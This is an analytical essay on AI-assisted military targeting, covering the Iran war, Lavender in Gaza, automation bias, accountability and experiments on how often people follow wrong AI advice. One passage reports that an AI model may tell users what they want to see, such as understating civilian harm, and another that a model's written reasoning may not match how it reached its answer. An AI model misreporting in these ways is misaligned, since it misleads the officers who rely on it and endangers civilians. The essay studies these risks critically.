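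Chinese military writers disagree more than this exchange suggests about how much to leave to machines. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese-language sources, found officers who expected combat to become too fast for human thought. One of them, Chen Hanghui, thought that people would then have to hand much of their decision-making to machines. Others describe a division of labour in which the commander leads and the machine assists. They have a political reason to prefer this, because the Party insists on controlling the army and would be reluctant to share that control with software. Officers' publications are an uncertain guide to what they would do in a war, but they do not support the assumption that China has decided to remove its commanders from decisions.

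Slotkin also pointed out that the United States began arms control talks with the Soviet Union without trusting it. The comparison is imperfect, since warheads are easier to count than minutes of review, but it shows that rivalry need not rule out every limit. A country can also adopt some restraints whatever its rival does, such as checking a factory target a second time when this does not delay any attack that matters.

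The Iran war showed that US forces can strike on a very large scale with AI support against a much weaker opponent. Iran's air force went from at least 30 flights a day to none, according to Cooper's *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026). The war did not test whether the side with faster AI would beat an opponent with comparable aircraft, missiles and software.

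### Relief for tired and overloaded people

The second argument, which would matter even without a race, is that people judge poorly when they are exhausted, frightened or flooded with information, as the crew of the USS Vincennes were. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) how intelligence analysts used to watch drone video for 16 hours a day, looking for tiny signs of a threat. Project Maven began as an attempt to relieve them of this work. Stanley says advanced AI searches large amounts of data faster than an analyst working alone, and often more accurately.

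The older Pentagon figures that put Maven well behind human analysts at identifying objects seem to contradict Stanley, but they date from 2024 or earlier, and an average does not show how an analyst performs in the fifteenth hour of a shift. Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that AI and people both make mistakes on their own, and that the aim is to combine them so that decisions become better as well as faster (Rev, *Military Innovation Hearing*). He gave no error rates for people, software or the two together.

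AI could free time for judgement by sorting easy cases from hard ones. For example, a team with ten hours of analysts' time and 200 possible targets can spend three minutes on each. If software correctly sets aside 190 as duplicates, old reports or plainly irrelevant sites, the team can spend an hour on each of the remaining ten. This gain depends on the software sorting correctly, because analysts may never review a target that it misjudges with high confidence and sets aside.

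AI can save even more time in planning. In his written testimony, *On Science and Technology Posture* (2026), Michael described how the 18th Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce an operations order, the document that sets out what a force must do and how. An order for a corps, a formation of several divisions, can exceed 2,000 pages and has usually taken six to nine months to write. Nine writers with AI finished one for an exercise in six weeks. A staff that saves five months could use the time to compare several plans or have a hostile reviewer look for flaws in the chosen one. Michael did not say whether the corps did so, or how good the order was. Officers learn where a plan is weak by arguing over it line by line, and they might learn less if AI drafts it.

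Supporters add that better-informed commanders would kill fewer civilians. Software could compare a target file with this week's imagery and warn that a building once used by soldiers now has a playground. It could also identify a smaller weapon or an hour when the street is empty. Such checks might prevent errors like the school strike in Minab, which preliminary findings linked to an outdated database entry. Cooper does not treat protecting civilians as a limit on the campaign. He wrote to his commanders on 26 May that commitment to the law of armed conflict "is not a constraint on our lethality", as Breaking Defense reported in *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026).

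The public evidence for this benefit is thin. When Representative Sara Jacobs asked how the Pentagon builds civilian protection into the design and testing of AI targeting tools, Stanley first said this was not his organisation's responsibility and referred her to the policy staff. Pressed further, he said his office considers civilian harm "every day" and wants AI to minimise collateral damage. A convincing case would need a comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, for similar targets, and none of the officials offered one. The mechanism is plausible, but it works only if someone uses the software to look for reasons not to strike.

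### Which decisions have deadlines of minutes

The speed argument is strongest where the enemy sets the deadline. Many military decisions have a different clock, as these typical cases show.

| Decision | What sets the deadline | Time usually available |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming missile or drone | Its flight time | Seconds to minutes |
| Strike a launcher that is about to fire | The crew's preparations | Minutes |
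| Strike a moving vehicle or person | How long the target stays in view, and whether it will reappear | Minutes to days |
| Strike a weapons factory | The campaign schedule | Days or longer, unless the enemy is emptying it |
| Write a campaign plan | The date on which leaders intend to act | Weeks or months |

The Iran war involved both urgent decisions and ones that could wait. By Cooper's count, US and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, and in each case the defenders had only the weapon's flight time to respond. But more than 1,450 of some 13,500 US strikes, about 11 percent, hit weapons factories, which cannot move. Most of the other strikes are harder to classify. Roughly 800 hit drone-launching units and drone storage, a category that combines crews who may have been about to fire with warehouses that could have been struck later. The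 figures therefore do not show what share of the campaign required decisions within minutes.

Commanders have reasons to hurry even against fixed targets. A working factory ships more missiles each day, officers leave their headquarters once the first bombs fall, and a longer war may kill more people on both sides. These are good reasons to save days, but they rarely explain why an officer should have one minute instead of thirty to review a target. A surprise attack takes a lot of preparation, but the United States chose when to start the war, so its staff could examine many buildings without rushing before the first strike on 28 February.

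Michael's own example of extreme speed is defensive. In a discussion of whether to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, he told senators that a planned interceptor in space might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. He concluded that policy must allow for "different risk levels". This is sensible, but the same reasoning that supports less human involvement when there are 90 seconds to stop a missile supports more when there are several days to plan a strike on a factory. Some advocates also think AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis, where a wrong decision would do far more harm than any lost battle.

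Organisations can create time pressure for themselves, because an officer whose superiors track cycle time has a reason to rush decisions that could wait. Under the January strategy, the priority projects must report their deployment speed and operational cycle times every month, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources. Hegseth also called for measuring how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, but he named no measure of wrongly chosen targets or of time spent on review.

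### Where the saved time goes

A staff that saves time with AI can use that time to question each target more closely or to complete more targets. For example, a team with 100 working hours that needs ten hours to prepare and check each target can complete ten. If AI reduces the necessary work to one hour per target, the team can complete the same ten and spend nine extra hours questioning each, or it can complete 100 and question each no more than before. Whether it does one of these or something in between depends on what commanders ask for.

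American officials mostly advertise the volume of strikes that AI makes possible. Stanley told Congress that AI had enabled the 13,000 strikes of the Iran war and compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He contrasted this with Iraq and Afghanistan, where larger operations required more people. He described the tools as amplifying human judgement but gave no figure for how long anyone spent judging. Michael, speaking at a special operations conference in 2026, insisted that "we're not trying to remove human analysts" (Inside Unmanned Systems, *The Asymmetric Edge*, 2026), but the military could keep its analysts and still give each of them ten times as many targets.

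The pace of the war is consistent with this reading but does not prove it. US forces hit more than 5,500 targets in the first 12 days, or about 460 a day, and roughly 290 a day over the remaining 26. On the twelfth day, President Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target". By then staff should have had more time for each decision, but the Pentagon has not disclosed whether reviews became longer. Daily totals also do not show how long analysts spent preparing each target, and they may have studied some sites for years.

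Finding targets may not have been the main limit. Stanley said in September that the war had exposed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). If a force has more approved targets than missiles to hit them, approving another one faster doesn't help. It would do better to use the time to check whether the targets at the top of the list belong there.

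Cooper's promise that a human will make the final decision is consistent with his case for speed, because he describes software that speeds up the work before that decision. David Deptula, the retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, likewise separates AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it (Task & Purpose). That distinction is harder to maintain in practice. Once software prepares a strike in seconds, an officer who needs ten minutes to review it becomes the slowest part of the process, and the arguments for speed also become arguments for shortening the review.

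Conley described people using his threat-warning tool as "on the loop" of a process that they used to carry out themselves. This is easy to defend for a warning that keeps an aircraft away from a missile, since a false alarm only causes a detour, but a false identification in a strike can kill a family. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations, accepts that AI could determine targets, but he says that humans must be sure it will deliver violence "only where we intend it" (Toropin, 2026, *Special operations commander says while AI could determine targets*). Officers need time to become sure. Commanders could guarantee that time by setting a minimum review period for targets that can wait and keeping rapid approval for those that cannot, which would leave the defence against incoming missiles as fast as it is now.

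## The case that human approval alone is not enough

Extra review time helps only if reviewers can use it to learn something the software has not already supplied, and critics of current practice say they often cannot. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses including Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

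People who worry that a person can approve every action without exercising judgement disagree about what to do. A joint statement that Amnesty International (2026) published in June asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain, including for decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would keep the software and redesign the human role around it. An approval shows judgement only if the officer would have withheld it had the recommendation been wrong, and several features of AI-assisted work make officers less likely to reject a wrong recommendation.

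### How a reviewer loses control

The software has usually shaped the decision before the reviewer sees it. For example, a system might search records on 2,000 buildings and give an officer ten, each with a short summary. The summary for one building might mention an intercepted call about weapons but leave out delivery records suggesting it is a bakery. The officer could read all ten summaries carefully and still have no reason to object. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that an AI model may produce what its users want to see, such as by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Users are also less likely to question an output that fits what they already expect.

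The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), by the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl, gives an example of an assumption introduced much earlier. Software that looks for suspicious movement in how people walk may wrongly flag a disabled civilian as a threat because their gait was missing from its training data. If the reviewer also finds the movement suspicious, the mistake will probably go unnoticed.

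Reviewers may also lack the time or the independent evidence to check what they see. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that AI produces more material than people can process, and that an officer could approve a partly invented intelligence assessment within seconds. The lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued in *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024) that this tempo harms civilians. More time would not supply independent evidence. An analyst who confirms a match by opening the target folder has not checked it independently if the software made the match from the same folder.

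Disagreeing with software can be riskier for the person using it than agreeing. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes organisations that demand a long written justification from anyone who departs from a recommendation and none from anyone who follows it. The paper cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict offending but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. Physicians who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions, may be flagged as overprescribers. A military reviewer could face similar incentives. An officer who rejects a launcher as a target may have to explain that decision alone if it later fires, but would share the blame for a bad target that everyone else had also approved.

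Skill also fades with disuse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026) explain this using Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating about particular cases. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, and they support the use of AI. They worry that officers who regularly let software deliberate for them will get worse at deliberating, even if the software improves each decision. They do not test this on officers. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in aviation and medicine which found that heavy reliance on automation erodes existing skills and gives newcomers fewer chances to acquire them. They add that people who practise less come to trust themselves less, which makes them more willing to defer.

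Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, but adds that human intervention can itself cause accidents. More frequent intervention is therefore not necessarily safer. For example, when a US Navy F/A-18 is catapulted from an aircraft carrier, pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. They still monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft.

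This is a good argument against adding human control by reflex, but it applies poorly to many targeting decisions. The Navy has launched these aircraft many times, the physics is well understood, and everyone knows within seconds whether a launch has worked. A force usually gets slower and poorer feedback on its strikes, so it has much less evidence to justify the same trust.

### Lavender

The most disputed example of approval without judgement comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, published an investigation of Lavender, a system that compiled data on individuals for targeting. In Ringquist and Thompson's summary, the system's list held an estimated 37,000 people, officers treated its results as recommendations for lethal action within 20 seconds or less, and the process had an error rate of about 10 percent. The officers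 mainly checked whether the person was male. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked suspected militants to their homes, which Israeli forces then bombed.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could go through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target was male could remove women whom the software had marked wrongly, but none of the wrongly marked men.

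The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Ringquist and Thompson also note that critics of the Israeli systems often overgeneralise and overlook that people still made the decisions that the software supported.

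Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The figures come from anonymous officers, and it is unclear how far one error rate applies to the whole list, or whether practice was the same in every unit and month. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination of every target and still give its analysts only 20 seconds for each one. The critics object to how people made the decisions, so pointing out that people made them does not refute the criticism.

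Jovchevski and colleagues dispute some scholars' view that Lavender is a case of automation bias. In their view, analysts show this bias only if they could reasonably have examined contrary evidence. If analysts had no realistic chance to verify a name, the killings resulted from wrongful use of the system, or even malicious misuse. This moves much of the responsibility from the analysts to the people who set the pace. It also affects the remedy, because training in critical thinking would do little for someone who has 20 seconds per name.

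### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of bias among people who do have a chance to check. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the software without looking at accessible evidence that contradicts it. In *strong* automation bias, a person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the software anyway. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the right expertise could recognise it as contradictory if they made the effort. A file that an analyst's workload leaves no time to open does not count.

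Suppose an analyst's software has labelled a building an arms depot, but the photograph shows a playground. Her automation bias is weak if she approves the target without opening the photograph, and strong if she opens it, notices the playground, thinks the building is probably a school and still approves the target because the software is usually right.

Weak bias amounts to negligence, and most people would blame the analyst for it. Strong bias is stranger, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite two examples. In an experiment, pathologists gave up their own correct estimates after seeing wrong ones from an AI. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the US Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

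Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to an AI can be biased even when someone is unsure of their own opinion and the tool has a better record, which a sceptic might say makes deferring rational. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few people who earn their living this way, but defers to it because it has generally been accurate. On their account this is bias because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. Whether trust is excessive depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user is.

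They give two reasons why strong bias is wrong. One is that it damages the operator's autonomy. An operator who defers may be acting against their own belief, or may have stopped seeing themselves as entitled to decide. They admit that the point about belief does not cover operators who are merely undecided.

Their other reason concerns the people the decision affects. An organisation keeps a person in the loop for life-and-death decisions so that someone will treat the software's output as open to challenge. That person owes a justification based on the case itself, such as what the building is and who is inside. The system's general reliability is a reason to trust it, but does not by itself justify this particular attack. The analyst in the example therefore fails in her duty even if the building turns out to be an arms depot, because she approved the strike without settling whether it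 would hit a school. Jovchevski and colleagues go further, arguing that a fatal error by a human who defers to the software is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine formally given the decision.

That last claim is hard to accept from the victim's side, since the harm is the same. The broader argument also has a potentially large exception. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot check, or cannot check in a reasonable time. Supporters of military AI could say that this describes much of what these systems do.

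Reliability can also be a good reason to rely on something. Doctors trust blood tests without redoing the chemistry, but a good doctor also asks whether the result fits the patient and orders a second test if it does not. The argument is convincing against an analyst who sees a playground and says nothing, but much less so against one who relies on a well-tested tool and has found nothing wrong.

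### Blame for the person nearest the failure

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame can fall on a person who had little real control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

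One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them during an emergency. A public account that blames only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the system to work this way.

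Elish's concern differs from the responsibility gap because in her cases someone is quickly blamed, and investigators may then stop looking. The same could happen with Lavender if an analyst were punished for approving the wrong name in 20 seconds and investigators never asked who had decided that 20 seconds was enough.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways support a popular reform, in which the Pentagon would designate a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement where AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want operators to review each target carefully at every stage. If the designated person is a junior officer who cannot slow the process down, the reform creates the scapegoat that Elish described. Designating a commander who can set the pace, add reviewers or stop using the software would be fairer and probably more effective.

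What people are accountable for also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people used an automated aid while also doing a separate tracking task. Those accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance made fewer errors of commission and omission than those accountable only for the tracking task or for nothing. Other researchers doubt that accountability reliably helps, and the experiment did not involve soldiers. Still, the result suggests that a unit accountable mainly for its cycle time should not expect the same benefit.

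Rules can require human approval without ensuring real oversight. Lawmakers have proposed extending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Tsotniashvili told Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026) that the change was a step forward but that oversight must be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". He warned that without ways to hold people accountable, the rule might preserve the appearance of human control while actual control continued to erode.

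### Software that invites disagreement

Several remedies would change what the reviewer sees. Jovchevski and colleagues favour "epistemic friction", features that make a user stop and think before accepting a recommendation.

A *reflection machine* asks the user questions and offers no answer of its own, so the user has less to defer to. Before an officer approved a strike on a warehouse, for example, it might ask what else could explain the lorries outside, or which fact would change the officer's mind. Its developers first proposed such tools for medicine. The research that Jovchevski and colleagues cite suggests that the questions can encourage critical thinking, but it doesn't show that users then reject more bad advice without also rejecting more good advice. Users may also learn to type whatever the machine will accept. The proposed solution is to vary the follow-up questions according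 to what the user writes, but over months the user and a language model may adapt to each other until the questions are no longer challenging.

A *defeater* gives the user a reason to doubt the recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as a warning that the photograph is eight months old. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, such as evidence that children enter the building each morning. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias because they show the user contrary evidence. Rebutting defeaters would help most with weak bias, where the user has not looked at such evidence. A user with strong bias has already seen contrary evidence and set it aside, so displaying it more prominently may or may not change the outcome.

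Defeaters remain a design proposal, which Buijsman, one of the three authors, helped to develop. Too many warnings could overload users or get them into the habit of clicking past, and Jovchevski and colleagues leave the right number to further research. Defeaters also depend on the system having the contrary evidence, so the software cannot show the children if nobody recorded them.

Having the software explain its suggestions can make it seem better understood without making it more accurate. Some studies found that explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and in some cases made the bias worse. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more.

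Visible provenance would show the reviewer how old each claim is, who last confirmed it, and whether two reports that seem to support each other came from one source. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep logs and readable records of an AI model's reasoning, and to buy systems whose records are faithful. Faithfulness is important because a model can write a plausible account that does not match how it reached its answer.

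Logs would also help investigators after a strike. When asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir. Investigators who cannot establish whether AI was used have little chance of finding out whether anyone questioned the software. There is still little direct evidence that provenance displays help busy reviewers catch more errors.

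### Time, training and people who disagree

Other remedies change the organisation around the reviewer. The most obvious is protected review time, which the evidence suggests would reduce harm but would not stop reviewers from deferring to the software. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it under pressure, their estimates were much further off. Because people can defer even when they have plenty of time, protected time needs to come with a task, such as opening the original image or finding one source that the software did not use.

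Training could teach officers when a system tends to fail. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, recommend training and protocols that help operators assess the software's output and the legal, strategic and humanitarian effects of a decision. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to practise staff work with and without AI.

Expertise alone offers limited protection against automation bias. In one study of mammograms, wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. In an older study of pilots, the experienced ones were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Neither study tested people trained to resist this bias, so they do not show that such training fails. Training may help, but it may also make people overconfident.

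Armed forces can also assign staff to a red team, a group whose task is to attack a plan or assessment. After an official inquiry criticised the way Britain went to war in Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook in 2018 that encourages everyone involved in planning an operation to challenge assumptions. In 2022 it set up an office for this purpose, which runs red teams and wargames. Assigning the task makes it easier for junior officers to speak up, because their superiors expect them to object.

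Organised dissent has a mixed record, because dissenters can be wrong and leaders can choose the ones they want to hear. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B challenged the CIA's assessments of Soviet military power. The agency revised its estimates, but many of Team B's alarming claims later proved exaggerated. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office supplied an alternative to the CIA's intelligence. The office's head called such criticism healthy, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the policy the government already preferred. A red team for AI would need its own access to the original data, enough distance from the targeting staff to resist pressure, and a commander willing to listen.

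Greipl thinks that safeguards at the moment of decision, including time requirements, may reduce the risks but will probably not be enough, because too many assumptions enter earlier, when engineers choose the data and officials choose which system to buy. If the software has learned to treat a limp as a threat, it is better for testers to discover this before a war than for an analyst to catch it one case at a time. Kahn is more hopeful that armed forces can do this kind of work, since they already test equipment extensively and have unusual control over how their people train and operate.

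### What friction would cost

Supporters of faster decisions can object that every question, warning and second opinion takes time. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this objection for urgent decisions and limit their proposals to tasks without severe time pressure.

Adding review time for targets that can wait mainly requires more staff. At the Iran war's rate of about 340 targets a day, ten more minutes of review for each would have taken about 57 hours a day, or seven officers working eight-hour shifts. If officers reviewed ten proposals for every strike, about 70 officers would have been needed. That is a small part of the staff saving that Maven's supporters advertise when they compare a cell of 20 people with one of 2,000. Because the officers could work in parallel, the force could strike as many targets a day as before, with each attack coming ten minutes later. It might be harder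 to find 70 people with the right training than to accommodate the delay.

When ten minutes would be too long, commanders can do more thinking in advance. Jovchevski and colleagues describe military designs that assign moral decisions to the phase of an operation in which someone has the authority, knowledge and time to make them. For instance, before an air patrol begins hunting for launchers, a commander could decide which areas are off limits, what kinds of evidence are sufficient and when the crew must break off. The crew would then have a narrower question to answer in the last minute. This works less well in a situation nobody foresaw.

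Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse for failing to take the precautions the law requires.

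## How often people follow wrong AI advice

The dispute over human approval is partly about how often reviewers accept bad advice. In experiments, the rate ranged from about 8 to 80 percent, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Some participants could check the advice against a picture, some could compare it only with a fading memory, and others had asked an assistant for help with a puzzle. A few hundred participants were military cadets, and none reviewed real targets.

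### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants learned which features to look for and practised on five aircraft with immediate feedback. They then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. After most answers, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

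Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of recommendations. How often they did so on AI advice varied with their background in AI, which the researchers measured with a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They think complete novices are wary of AI, beginners trust it too much, and experienced people know when to question it.

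However, the curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether they corrected a mistake after good advice or gave up a right answer after bad advice. Another result supports the interpretation better. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those who knew a lot. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so there are few people at the top of the scale.

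Most participants were also bad at the task. They correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who suspect they are guessing have good reason to take advice. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong later changed their answers after more than 25 percent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

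### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They had invited 529 cadets through a compulsory course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets who took part with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured over-reliance using only the AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the right answer by comparing the wings and tail with a guide.

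| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting a correct AI answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The table gives two rates for each group because the denominators differ. The lower rates, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public, appear to be shares of all easy trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. Each cadet had five easy rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which should produce about 524 trials, close to the 516 counted. If the advice was wrong in half of these, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 cases, or just under 8 percent. The same calculation gives 18 percent for the public.

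These estimates closely match the results of a regression that Kahn and colleagues ran on 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The regression's figures, 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, are therefore the better estimates of how often people follow wrong AI advice. On either measure, the cadets followed it less than half as often as the public.

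The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because they probably include many cadets who had already given the right answer. The study appears to count any cadet who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice, even one who called an aircraft friendly, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept the answer. This could explain why the study recorded 229 rejections by cadets, which would be 89 percent of their trials with correct advice if there were about 258 such trials. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. They still conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but these counts do not establish that.

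Counting switches also misses cases where the participant and the AI make the same mistake. The participant then has no reason to switch, and the wrong answer stands. If first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as those during practice, cadets would have been wrong at first in 23 percent of the trials with wrong advice and switched to a wrong answer in another 8 percent. About 31 percent of the AI's errors would therefore have survived. For the public, the total would be about 66 percent. These estimates are rough, but they show that a reviewer who is bad at the task can let many errors through without deferring to the software.

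### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew much more about AI than the public sample and were warier of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way. The cadets also responded to test results as officers should, switching nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing. The comparable public barely distinguished between the two.

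The regression gives less support to the training explanation. Only membership of the West Point group significantly predicted who followed wrong advice; knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI and practice scores did not. The academy's training may have helped in a way the survey did not measure, but cadets might also have tried harder, had more practice at recognising aircraft, or differed from other students before they arrived.

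The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues consider the surveys comparable because the pictures and the task had not changed. That reasoning holds for the pictures, but people may have learned in the meantime to react differently to advice from an "AI algorithm".

The test was also much simpler than reviewing a target. It took a median of 12 minutes, each question had two possible answers, and mistakes harmed nobody. An officer may have to judge whether a building is an arms depot, how old the evidence is and who lives next door. Participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer who opens a ranked list sees the software's answer first. This difference probably makes the results look better than they would in a targeting cell. The test also could not measure errors of omission, because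 nobody had to notice anything missing from the advice.

### When people cannot check the advice

People deferred to the AI far more often in an experiment that removed the evidence before they decided. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. After the participant answered, a robot gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions warned that mistakes could kill children. The robot had said that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

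When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in a laboratory version reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. The 423 people in an online version did so 67.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire at similar rates. The robot's appearance and manner made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of those with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

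Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust and suggest that participants might have become suspicious of a robot that disagreed with them half the time. That would have been difficult, because someone who was right 72 percent of the time would also disagree with a 90 percent accurate robot in about a third of cases, or about four of 12 rounds instead of six. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

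The laboratory participants' behaviour was more understandable than the headline numbers make it seem. Those who changed their minds had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than to change "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the stakes seriously.

Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military threat detection and that researchers should test people with relevant expertise. The experiment applies most to reviewers who receive a label without the image behind it. They may doubt the software but have little evidence to check it against, and participants in that position usually deferred, even to random advice.

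### Time limits, money and feedback

People also accept wrong answers that they could check for themselves. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave people short reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

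In a laboratory study of 359 people, 121 worked alone and the others could consult an AI chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation each time. When participants consulted it, they adopted its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time and its correct answers 92.7 percent of the time.

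The 79.8 percent overstates how much harm the chatbot did. Participants consulted it on only about half of the problems, presumably often those they found hard, and many would have chosen the tempting answer without help. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, so bad advice lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. They were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

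Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help their own reasoning. The experiment recorded participants' answers but not their reasoning, so it cannot show how many considered the explanation carefully and were convinced.

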